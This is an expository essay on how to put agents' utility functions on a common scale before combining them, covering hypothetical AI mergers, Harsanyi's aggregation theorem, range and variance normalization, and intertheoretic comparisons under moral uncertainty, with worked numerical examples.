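# How to put rival agents' utilities on a common scale before merging their objectives

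## Why a sum of two utility functions needs a choice of scale

Two agents with conflicting goals can fight, trade or merge. Agents that merge replace themselves with a single new agent that combines their goals and controls everything they controlled. The idea comes mostly from writing about superintelligent AIs (systems far more capable than people), which might be able to rewrite their own goals or check each other's programs in ways that people cannot. The usual proposal is that the merged agent should maximise a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities. This instruction is incomplete because an agent's preferences do not determine the scale of its utility numbers. Two engineers can therefore describe the same pair of agents correctly, apply the same weights, and build merged agents that do different things.

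Dai (2008) posted an early version of the proposal, *trade or merge?*, to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Companies that merge save on bargaining and enforcing contracts, but they take on agency costs, the ongoing expense of getting people inside the firm to act in its interest. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid those costs by building a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, verifying its goals once, during construction, and then transferring their information and assets to it. If that is right, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

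The blogger Scott Alexander later told the story with an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. He published the post on April 1, which Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* notes gives him plausible deniability. Both AIs can predict how a war between them would go, so they avoid it by merging into one AI that shares both sets of values "in proportion to their strength", for example 60–40 if the paperclip AI would win 60% of the time. Splitting the universe would also avoid the war, but a merged AI can put each resource to the use it suits best.

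Suppose one AI's utility is the number of paperclips, the other's is the number of thumbtacks, and a kilogram of metal makes 1,000 paperclips or 2,000 thumbtacks. With weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, a kilogram is worth 600 as paperclips and 800 as thumbtacks, so the merged AI makes only thumbtacks, and the paperclip AI gets nothing despite being the stronger party. Measuring both products in kilograms instead changes neither AI's preferences, but the same metal is now worth 0.6 as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, so the merged AI makes only paperclips.

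### How choices between gambles produce a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected number. These numbers represent the agent's preferences, not its pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent has such a function if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and its preferences do not form cycles (transitivity). If it ranks three gambles best, middle and worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good to it as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not reverse its preference (independence).

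We can construct an agent's utility function by assigning 1 to its best outcome and 0 to its worst. For any outcome in between, we offer the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of *p* at which the agent is indifferent between the two.

The agent's choices didn't require the values 1 and 0, though. Setting the best outcome to 50 and the worst to −10 would have produced different numbers but the same ranking of every gamble. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation, gives a new function that describes the same preferences. These changes preserve the ratios between gaps. If the step from tea to coffee is three times the step from water to tea in one version of an agent's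 utility function, it is three times as large in all of them.

Those gaps have meaning in the agent's own behaviour, and Harsanyi (2008) gives a test for comparing them in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If an agent could move from A to A′ or from B to B′, the first gain is larger exactly when the agent prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. No similar test compares one agent's gain with another's, because each agent chooses only by its own preferences, and those stay the same whatever multiplier an observer applies to its utilities.

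Temperature scales also have an arbitrary multiplier and constant, but this causes no trouble because anyone can put a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer into the same ice water and then the same boiling water, and work out the conversion. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that for utilities "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" of this sort. Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this remark at the start of *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, where they try to supply one.

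### Constants drop out and multipliers do not

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Agents A and B face six outcomes.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | B's utility, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | **1.3** | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | **2.0** |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
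| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the original numbers picks outcome 1, with a total of 1.3 against 1.0 for outcome 4. Outcomes 2 and 3 tie with outcome 1 throughout, so outcome 1 can stand for all three. Doubling B's numbers before adding picks outcome 4, with 2.0 against 1.6, even though B's preferences are the same in both columns. For example, B is indifferent between outcome 1 for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of outcome 4 and a 70% chance of outcome 6, because both have an expected utility of 0.3 on the original numbers and 0.6 on the doubled numbers.

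Adding a constant does no such damage. If B's numbers all rise by 5, outcome 1 scores 6.3 and outcome 4 scores 6.0, and the gap between them is the same 0.3 as before. The algebra is short. Write A(x) and B(x) for the two utilities of outcome x, with weights *p* and *q*, so that the merged agent maximises *p*·A(x) + *q*·B(x). Now replace A(x) with *a*·A(x) + *c* and B(x) with *b*·B(x) + *d*. The sum becomes

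*pa*·A(x) + *qb*·B(x) + (*pc* + *qd*).

The bracket is the same for every outcome, so it cannot affect which outcome comes first. The multipliers *a* and *b* still scale the utilities. Dropping the bracket and dividing by *pa* leaves A(x) + *k*·B(x), where *k* = *qb*/*pa*, so *k* alone determines what the merged agent will do. In the example, outcome 1 wins when 1 + 0.3*k* is greater than *k*, which means *k* is below 10/7, or about 1.43. Outcome 4 wins when *k* is above that. With equal weights, proposed rules for choosing the scale can select different outcomes. Giving both agents the same range makes *k* equal to 1, so outcome 1 wins, while giving them the same variance makes *k* about 1.65, so outcome 4 wins.

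Weight and scale appear in *k* only as a product. Doubling B's weight has the same effect as doubling all of B's utilities, so "the agents have equal weight" is meaningless until someone fixes the unit of utility for each agent.

Harsanyi makes the same distinction using two kinds of interpersonal comparison. We can compare levels, such as whether Ann is better off than Ben, or differences, such as whether Ann would gain more than Ben from some change. A sum requires common units, and therefore comparisons of differences, but its zero points don't matter. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle judges a society by its worst-off members. At least in the version that uses utilities, it requires comparisons of levels to identify who is worst off, but not comparisons of differences.

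### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The paper starts with the view of earlier welfare economists, who treated social welfare as a sum of utilities that one could measure and compare by intuition. Followers of Vilfredo Pareto had persuaded the profession to reject that view, but Harsanyi derived the sum from much weaker premises.

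Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the aggregation theorem with three conditions. Each individual's ranking of gambles satisfies the expected-utility axioms. The group's ranking satisfies them too. And the group respects unanimity: if every individual finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the group ranks it strictly higher. It follows that the group ranks gambles by the expected value of

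W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where each uᵢ is a utility function for individual i and each weight wᵢ is positive.

With two agents one can see the reason in a picture. Plot every gamble as a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Two gambles at the same point leave both agents indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well, and its ranking can depend only on the position of the point. The group also obeys the expected-utility axioms, so an even mixture of two gambles has to lie midway between them in the group's utility, just as it lies midway between them on the plot. A function that behaves like this is linear. Its lines of indifference are straight and parallel, and unanimity makes them slope downwards. Nothing in the three conditions fixes how steep they are, and the steepness is the ratio of the weights. (Harsanyi's own proof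 contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors supplied several sound ones.)

Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, though people sometimes cite it as if it told a group to count everyone equally. Greaves's formula can encourage that impression because it is an unweighted sum, but it requires the right version of each utility function, and choosing those versions sets the weights implicitly through their scales. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that, for a given set of utility functions, the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights, and that any such guarantee would require giving the scale of each function some meaning. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) also locates the theorem's interpersonal comparisons in the weights.

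The theorem assumes that a group preference already exists and shows that some set of weights describes it. Two AIs about to merge have no group preference yet. They know that any merged agent meeting the conditions will maximise some weighted sum, which rules out many designs, but they still have to choose among infinitely many values of *k*.

Greaves mainly discusses another dispute about the theorem. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities built from gambles might not measure well-being, in which case their sum is not what the utilitarians wanted. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* raises the same worry about what the numbers mean. The objection matters a good deal for ethics but seems to matter less for a merger, where each AI wants the new agent to serve its preferences and has no obvious reason to care whether they track well-being. The scale problem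 arises whether or not the utilities measure well-being.

Two months after making the proposal, Dai noticed that the conditions themselves can fail to suit a merger. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines a paperclip AI and a staple AI, each of which gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed. An AI that maximises the sum will pursue whichever goal is likelier to succeed, even if only slightly, and the AI with the other goal, foreseeing this, will refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss between the goals, but a sum never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. Changing the scale does not help much. It can switch which goal the merged AI pursues, and at one exact value it produces a tie, but then the merged AI is merely indifferent between tossing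 the coin and pursuing either goal directly.

Dai's other example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a safe, and each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt means giving up something worth 2. Acting separately, each would try its own combination, because it expects 2.7 from the attempt, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Critch makes the general point in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) that Harsanyi's formula is the wrong one when the parties' beliefs differ. In the two-party model of *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Such policies need weights that shift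 over time towards the party whose beliefs gave the higher probability to what the agent went on to observe. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and Harsanyi's formula applies, but the scale still has to be chosen.

### The same problem between people and between moral theories

The problem long predates any discussion of merging AIs. Harsanyi introduces it with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To give the ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, you have to compare how much each friend would enjoy it. People make such judgements all the time, but preferences alone do not support them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives an example in which Alice likes coffee better than tea and Bob likes beer better than vodka. Nothing in their two utility functions gives a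 meaning to the claim that the difference in utility for Alice is twice the difference for Bob. Anyone who wants a government to maximise the sum of preference satisfaction therefore needs some other basis for comparing utilities between people.

The other version involves only one person, who is unsure which moral theory is true. A common proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. For each option, the person multiplies its choice-worthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory (the probability they give it) and adds the results across theories. They then pick the option with the highest total. This total is also a weighted sum, with credences as the weights, and the method works only if a unit of choice-worthiness is the same size in every theory.

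Average and total utilitarianism show how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose someone could quadruple the population but would halve average well-being by doing so. Average utilitarianism implies that this would be wrong, since the average falls. Total utilitarianism implies that it would be wrong to refuse, since four times as many people at half the level means twice the total. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe two ways to put the theories on a common scale. The first assumes that they assign the same values to worlds containing one person. In a world of 8 billion people with average well-being *w*, the change is then a loss of *w*/2 on the average view and a gain of 8 billion times *w* on the total view. Total utilitarianism prevails unless one's credence in it is below about one in 16 billion. The second assumes that they assign the same values to worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people.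 The gain on the total view then shrinks to almost nothing, and average utilitarianism prevails practically every time. The moral theories themselves give no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

The three cases use the same algebra, but the weights are based on credence for moral theories, usually on equality for people, and perhaps on strength for AIs. An AI can also refuse to merge, and a person can object to unfair treatment, but a theory can do neither. Some philosophers therefore conclude that if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent its stakes as small.

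### What a choice of scale might claim to achieve

A normalization is a rule that picks one version of each utility function so that the chosen versions can be added. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three claims that someone proposing such a rule might be making.

A rule that sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 can be defended in three ways. The strongest claim is that the rule matches how the utilities really compare, so the distance between best and worst is the same for everybody. A more modest claim is that real comparisons may exist and may differ from the rule's, but that we should depart from them for the sake of fairness. The standard example is the utility monster, an imaginary person whose preferences are so strong that a true sum would give that person nearly everything. One might scale down the monster's numbers while admitting that they were accurate.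 The third claim is that there is no fact about how the utilities compare, but that the rule provides a workable common scale on which the parties can reach an equitable agreement. Someone who thinks comparing voters' feelings is meaningless can still accept range voting on these terms, where voters score candidates on a fixed scale and the highest total wins.

An objection can defeat a rule under one of these claims and fail under another. Suppose that, in the six-outcome example, A is desperate and B is nearly indifferent about everything, but a rule gives both agents the same range. If the rule was meant to represent real strengths of preference, it is mistaken. If it was meant to be fair, the equal treatment may be exactly what its defenders wanted. If there is no fact about how strongly either agent feels, the objection has no basis, and the question is whether A and B would both agree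 to the rule.

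## Giving every agent the same range

Range normalization rescales each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. If *u* is an agent's utility function, and min and max are the lowest and highest values it takes, the rescaled utility of outcome x is

(*u*(x) − min) / (max − min).

The formula is undefined for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because its range is zero. The usual convention assigns such an agent a utility of 0 for every outcome, so it doesn't affect the total. Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for rescaling every agent's utilities this way and then adding them.

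In the six-outcome example, the original utilities of A and B already run from 0 to 1, so outcome 1 wins by 1.3 to 1.0. If engineers started with B's doubled numbers, they would divide them by a range of 2 and get the same result. The rule also gives the same utilities whether engineers count paperclips and thumbtacks or weigh them. With 100 kilograms of metal, each kilogram is worth 0.01 to either AI. If paperclips have a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, the merged AI makes only paperclips, so the thumbtack AI can still get nothing under a common range.

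Scores on this scale are probabilities, as in the construction of a utility function from gambles, so a gain of 0.1 is worth as much to any agent as a ten-percentage-point rise in its chance of getting its best outcome instead of its worst. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility represents only strength of preference, giving everyone the same range is the only way to compare it between people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject that claim in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, because other rules, such as equalising the variance, also use only the agents' own utilities. The case for equal ranges therefore needs further support, which economists have mostly looked for in axioms.

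### Which of Arrow's conditions to weaken

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could combine its members' rankings of options into one group ranking. He wanted the group's ranking to be complete and transitive, to follow the members wherever they all agree, and not to simply copy one member's ranking. He also imposed the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's choice from a set of available options may depend only on how the members rank those options. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this remains true when the members have utilities over gambles instead of only rankings, because the independence condition rules out using the extra information.

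Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weaken Arrow's conditions and show that exactly one rule satisfies the weakened versions. It rescales each agent's utilities to the 0–1 range and adds them. They mainly remove the part of Arrow's independence condition that makes the group ignore how strongly its members prefer one option to another. They quote an argument for removing it. To show from people's preferences that Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we must consider how each of them compares x and y with other options, and independence rules out those comparisons.

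*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* illustrates this with five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, and independence requires the group to choose between x and y using only the children's preferences between those two options. The example then adds conceivable but unavailable options, in each of which one of the other four children dies. On a 0–1 scale from dying to having 1,001 toys, one toy is worth almost nothing, so y wins with a total score close to 5, against 4 for x.

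The same paper points out that Arrow also relied on an unlisted condition, that the group uses a single ranking whatever is on the menu. Weakening either condition avoids the impossibility, and each choice leads to a different version of range normalization. Both versions depend on which options are comparable. An option is comparable if each agent considers it exactly as good as some gamble over the remaining options. If the group must ignore preferences about unavailable options only when those options are comparable, the range must cover every conceivable option. If the group must ignore all unavailable options, but its ranking may change when an option that is not comparable leaves the menu, the range must cover only the menu. In the children's example, the second version would choose x.

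### How the axioms lead to 0 and 1

*Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting*, a page on a website about voting methods, lists most of the axioms in plain words. Society is indifferent if everybody is, but it is not always indifferent. If only one person has any preferences, society does not always oppose them. Swapping people around changes nothing. Deleting an option that is equivalent to a lottery over other options leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged. The two remaining axioms, which are more technical, require a form of continuity and a weak positive response to people's preferences. The theorem needs at least three people and five options. Surprisingly, although none of these axioms mentions a best or worst outcome, together they single out a rule that scales each person's utilities using only those two outcomes.

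Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, found a much shorter proof that shows where the endpoints come from. They imagine watching a social planner who chooses between gambles on behalf of a group. Suppose the planner can shift one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst outcome to her best, but only by shifting some probability from Ben's best outcome to his worst, while everyone else is indifferent. The planner's choices show how many of Ben's percentage points one of Ann's is worth. Relative utilitarianism means that this number is one for every pair of people.

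Harsanyi's theorem allows other answers. The planner might decide that Ann has bad taste and almost ignore her, or might give Ben extra weight because his preferences are unusual and he belongs to a minority. Börgers and Choo add three conditions on the planner's choices:

- **Separability.** The exchange rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. With three or more people, it follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences, so the planner cannot protect Ben for being unusual.
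- **Invariance.** Suppose Ann ranks b between a and c, and everyone else is indifferent between the three. Some lottery over a and c is then as good as b for everybody, which makes b redundant. If Ann changes her mind about b but still ranks it between a and c, it remains redundant, and the exchange rates must not change.
- **Anonymity.** The planner treats people symmetrically.

We can use Invariance to show that Ann has the same weight whatever her preferences are, as long as her utilities run from 0 to 1. If we write any two sets of preferences she might have on this scale, we can get from one to the other by changing her utility for one outcome at a time, always keeping some other outcome at 1 and another at 0. At each step, the outcome that moves lies between a best and a worst outcome that stay fixed. Ann's weight does not depend on what the others prefer, so we can suppose that they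 are indifferent between these three outcomes. The moving outcome is then redundant, so by Invariance her weight cannot change. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, had reached separability differently, by dividing society into two groups and aggregating the preferences of each. If both groups prefer one lottery to another, then society should too. Dhillon also asked how a theory that begins with no comparisons between people can end with full ones, and attributed this mainly to anonymity, which rules out using different scales for different people. Dhillon published a later version of this work in 1998, and Börgers and Choo found a counterexample to one of its results. The errors affect both the statement and the proof of the main theorem, and Börgers and Choo did not know whether it could be repaired. The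 counterexample does not refute Dhillon and Mertens (1999), who use different axioms, although Börgers and Choo did find that one of the examples in that paper contradicts a side claim in it. Several later proofs reach the same rule independently, so the case for relative utilitarianism does not depend on the 1998 paper.

It is less clear how far the theorems apply to two AIs about to merge. The results of Dhillon and Mertens and of Börgers and Choo require at least three agents. Börgers and Choo also require more than six times as many options as agents, and they exclude cases where two agents have the same preferences. The theorems in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* cover two agents if there are at least eight conceivable outcomes. Börgers and Choo add that their axioms describe how a planner might choose and are not recommendations. Two AIs would need some reason to accept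 invariance in particular.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the rule to agents who disagree about probabilities by averaging their beliefs and adding their 0–1 utilities. This has the same problem as Dai's safe example, where an AI with averaged beliefs declined an attempt that both of the original AIs would have made.

### Equal strengths in opposite directions

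Most of these proofs compare what a planner would do under many different sets of preferences. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, instead use the preferences people actually have, as Harsanyi did, and add one condition. Society must be indifferent between two gambles when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent change in the person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst.

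We can carry out the proof on the six-outcome example. Compare outcome 4 for certain with a gamble that gives a 50% chance of outcome 1, a 35% chance of outcome 4 and a 15% chance of outcome 6. Moving from outcome 4 to the gamble raises A's expected utility from 0 to 0.5 and lowers B's from 1 to 0.5. The two changes are equally strong and opposite, so the merged agent must be indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem it maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, and it can be indifferent only if 0.5 times A's weight equals 0.5 times B's weight. The weights are therefore equal. Karni and Weymark show that a suitable pair of gambles always exists if, for each person, there are two gambles that matter to that person and to nobody else. With two agents, this excludes only those whose preferences are identical or exactly opposed, and those who are indifferent to everything. (If they are exactly opposed,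 their 0–1 utilities add up to 1 for every outcome, and the merged agent has no preferences at all.)

The weak point is that the definition of equal strength already uses the 0–1 scale. If we measured strength on a scale that gave each agent the same variance, the same proof would give equal weights on that scale. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgement that treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that such equality rests on ethics, not science. They offer several reasons for measuring strength with probabilities, including that it is natural and simplifies the calculations, but concede that these reasons are contentious. I think they are right to concede this for ethics. Their theorem is still useful to someone who already accepts the scale, because it shows that very little else is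 needed to get equal weights.

### Lockhart's rule for moral theories

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule for moral uncertainty in his 2000 book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, the rule assigns the same maximum degree of rightness to each theory's best available action and the same minimum to each theory's worst. If a theory ranks all the actions equally, they all count as maximally right. This normalization is narrow because it uses only the options in the decision at hand. A broad one would use all the decisions a person might face.

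Under this principle, when there are only two options, each theory that has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so an option's total is the credence in the theories that favour it. Someone deciding whether to quadruple the population while halving average well-being would follow whichever of average and total utilitarianism they found more likely, whatever the size of the population. If the two theories were instead matched at a world of one person, total utilitarianism would decide the choice even at a credence of one in several billion.

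This prevents a theory that people barely believe from dictating what they do, but it also discards information. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects that the principle treats theories equally even when more is at stake in the situation for one than for another. Suppose an action is slightly better than the alternative according to a theory with 51% credence, but is murder according to a theory with 49%. Lockhart's principle recommends the action. A broad range avoids this result because a slight preference takes up only a small part of the first theory's range.

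A second complaint is that the choice of endpoints is arbitrary. Sen noted in 1970 that we could treat everyone just as symmetrically by setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities add up to 1. With a fixed number of options, this equalises the gap between each person's worst and average utility. Sepielli later asked why we should not equalise the gap between the average and the best instead. A defender of equal ranges needs a test that the range passes and these alternatives fail.

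### Duplicates and indistinguishable situations

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives two such tests in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post based on work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. He compares five rules, applying each to the expected utilities of the policies an agent could follow. A policy here is a plan for what to do in every situation.

| What the rule sets to 1 | Same scale for a utility function and its negative | Ignores duplicate options | Treats indistinguishable situations as one |
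|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus average | No | No | Yes |
| Average minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Average gap between two options | Yes | No | No |

Adding a copy of an existing option doesn't affect range normalization, because each agent's highest and lowest utilities stay the same. The other four rules depend on an average over the options, which a copy can shift.

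To illustrate the last column, suppose a merged AI will choose between several projects after observing a faraway star, which may be either of two colours. Neither party cares about the star, but a policy now has to specify a project for each colour, and most policies specify two different ones. The expected utilities of those policies lie closer to the middle, and if the colours are equally likely, the variance over policies falls by half. The range stays the same, because the AI can still choose an agent's favourite project whatever the colour. If the star is visible in only some of the situations the AI might face, the variance falls most for the agent that cares most about those situations, and variance normalization then scales that agent's utilities up. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because it means we can't set irrelevant details aside before choosing the scale.

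These results impressed Armstrong, who had called range normalization the dumbest of the five rules and preferred to normalize by the gap between best and average. That gap measures how much an agent gains by acting well instead of at random. It is not obvious why the worst policy should matter, and giving it a role might invite extortion.

All five rules fail Arrow's independence condition and sometimes let an agent gain by misreporting its utilities. Adding a new option can extend an agent's range, though adding a copy of an existing one cannot. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding an option that one person likes best makes all that person's other preferences count for less, and may reverse society's ranking of the old options. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes Arrow's earlier observation that adding or removing even a dominated option, one that everybody would reject in favour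 of another, can affect the result. That paper's own index avoids this by taking the range over Pareto-efficient outcomes only.

### A theory with only two values

The most serious objection to range normalization is that it uses only the best and worst outcomes and ignores everything between them. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act that involves a lie is equally and maximally wrong, and every other act is fine. They have 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives and nothing is worse than ten billion agonised ones. The bounds are needed because a theory without a best and a worst outcome has no range to equalise. This person can save some happy lives by telling a lie.

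If a happy life counts as 1 and an agonised life as −1, the utilitarian range is 20 billion. Suppose a person is 99% sure that well-being is all that matters. With a broad range, the lie takes the absolutist theory from 1 to 0, a loss of 0.01 after multiplying by the credence. Each life saved gains 0.99 divided by 20 billion. The person would therefore have to let 200 million people die rather than lie, since the lie is worth telling only if it saves more than about 202 million lives.

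The absolutist theory puts every act at one end of its range or the other, so its full range is at stake whenever a lie is possible. Nearly all decisions involve only a tiny fraction of the utilitarian theory's range. Raising the utilitarian limits to a hundred billion lives would raise the threshold to about two billion, even though the decision is the same. A theory that ignored agony and counted only happy lives would have half the range, so each life would count for twice as much. One commenter on Armstrong's post complained that theories gain weight this way because nothing is very bad according to them, and that behaviour depends on situations that will almost certainly never arise.

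Lockhart's narrow version leads to the opposite choice. If the only options are to lie and save one life or to stay silent, they fall at opposite ends of each theory's range, so the theory with 99% credence wins. But it would win by the same margin if the lie only spared someone a headache, which is Sepielli's objection again.

A defender has a better reply, based on another comment on Armstrong's post. The range there covers the expected utilities of policies, not every conceivable outcome. No ordinary person can bring about ten billion happy lives or ten billion agonised ones. If the best policy open to this person is better than the worst by the equivalent of 1,000 lives, the threshold drops from 202 million lives to about ten. A single lie may also take up little of the absolutist theory's range, because the worst policy contains thousands of lies if the theory counts each one as a separate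 wrong. The difficulty remains for a theory on which a single lie is as bad as a lifetime of lying, and for an agent powerful enough to create or ruin billions of lives, as a merged superintelligence might be.

The defender can also challenge the demand to look at the middle of the range. A rule that took account of how the utilitarian options cluster would depend on how many options are in each part of the range, and that number changes when someone lists the same option twice. A rule that ignores duplicates therefore has to ignore the middle. Rivals looking for a scale they can both accept might well agree to this, because the equal-range rule gives each of them the same maximum influence and neither can gain by splitting options into copies. It is harder to accept for one person weighing moral theories, who wants to know how much is at stake and has little reason to think that one lie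 matters as much as the difference between ten billion happy lives and ten billion agonised ones.

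## Giving every agent the same variance

A rule that responds to the middle of the range has to measure how an agent's utilities spread out over all the options. Variance normalization uses the standard measure of spread. The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If *u* is an agent's utility function, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over the options, the rescaled utility of outcome x is

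(*u*(x) − *m*) / *s*.

Statisticians call these numbers z-scores and use them to compare quantities with different units. Subtracting the mean is optional, since adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change which outcome has the highest total. An agent that is indifferent between all the options is again an exception, and the rule leaves its utilities unchanged.

In the six-outcome example, A's utilities are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. B's utilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1, 0.3 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.304. Dividing each agent's utilities by its standard deviation gives outcome 1 a score of 2 for A and 0.99 for B, a total of 2.99. Outcome 4 scores 0 for A and 3.29 for B, so it now wins, whereas under equal ranges it lost to outcome 1 by 1.0 to 1.3.

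The verdict reverses because A's utilities are as spread out as they can be within a range of 1, with half of them at each end. B's mostly sit together at 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore stretches B's range to 3.29 units and A's only to 2. B's strong preference for outcome 4 gains weight because B has few other strong preferences. (This counts all six outcomes equally, and other ways of counting them can give other results.)

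Variance normalization also works for some theories that have no range to equalize. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no worst outcome and no best one, because one more happy person always makes the world better. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out that such a theory can still have a variance if the extreme options carry little enough weight. If the values grow too fast for the weights to offset them, the variance is infinite and the rule fails too.

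### The principle of equal say

The main case for the rule comes from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They start from the "principle of equal say", which holds that two moral theories should have equal influence over a person's decisions if the person has equal credence in them. The argument is a few years older than their paper, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) traces it to work by Cotton-Barratt in 2013 and MacAskill in 2014.

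The principle rests on neutrality, the idea that a method for acting under moral uncertainty should not favour some theories over others before anyone has weighed the evidence for them. If someone is very confident in a theory, whichever it is, the method should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory.

Matching theories at a point where they seem to agree can break this requirement. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a near-absolutist view, on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to compare the two is to assume that a life has the same value in both and that the second adds a very strong reason against lying. But even at one-in-a-million credence, that reason outweighs anything less than about 10⁹⁴ lives. This person should therefore practically never lie,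 even to save billions of lives, a result that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call perverse.

### Four shapes of theory

To see how different rules distribute influence, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare four kinds of theory, which differ in how their values are spread across the options. On a bipolar theory, the options cluster at two levels, as when violating rights is wrong, everything else is permissible, and options within each group differ little in value. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad. Utilitarianism with very distant upper and lower limits on value is an example. On a top-heavy theory, most options are near the top and a few are terrible, while on a bottom-heavy theory, most are near the bottom and a few are extremely good.

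They present the comparison in drawings, but we can put numbers on it using a version with ten options. In this version, the bipolar theory puts five options at 1 and five at 0. The outlier theory puts one at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. The top-heavy theory puts nine at 1 and one at 0, and the bottom-heavy theory puts one at 1 and nine at 0. The table shows the gap between each theory's best and worst options after rescaling under each rule, with the bipolar theory's gap set to 1.

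| What the rule equalises | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Average minus worst | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Armstrong also considered mean absolute difference, the average gap in value between two options, but not mean absolute deviation, the average distance in value from the median option.

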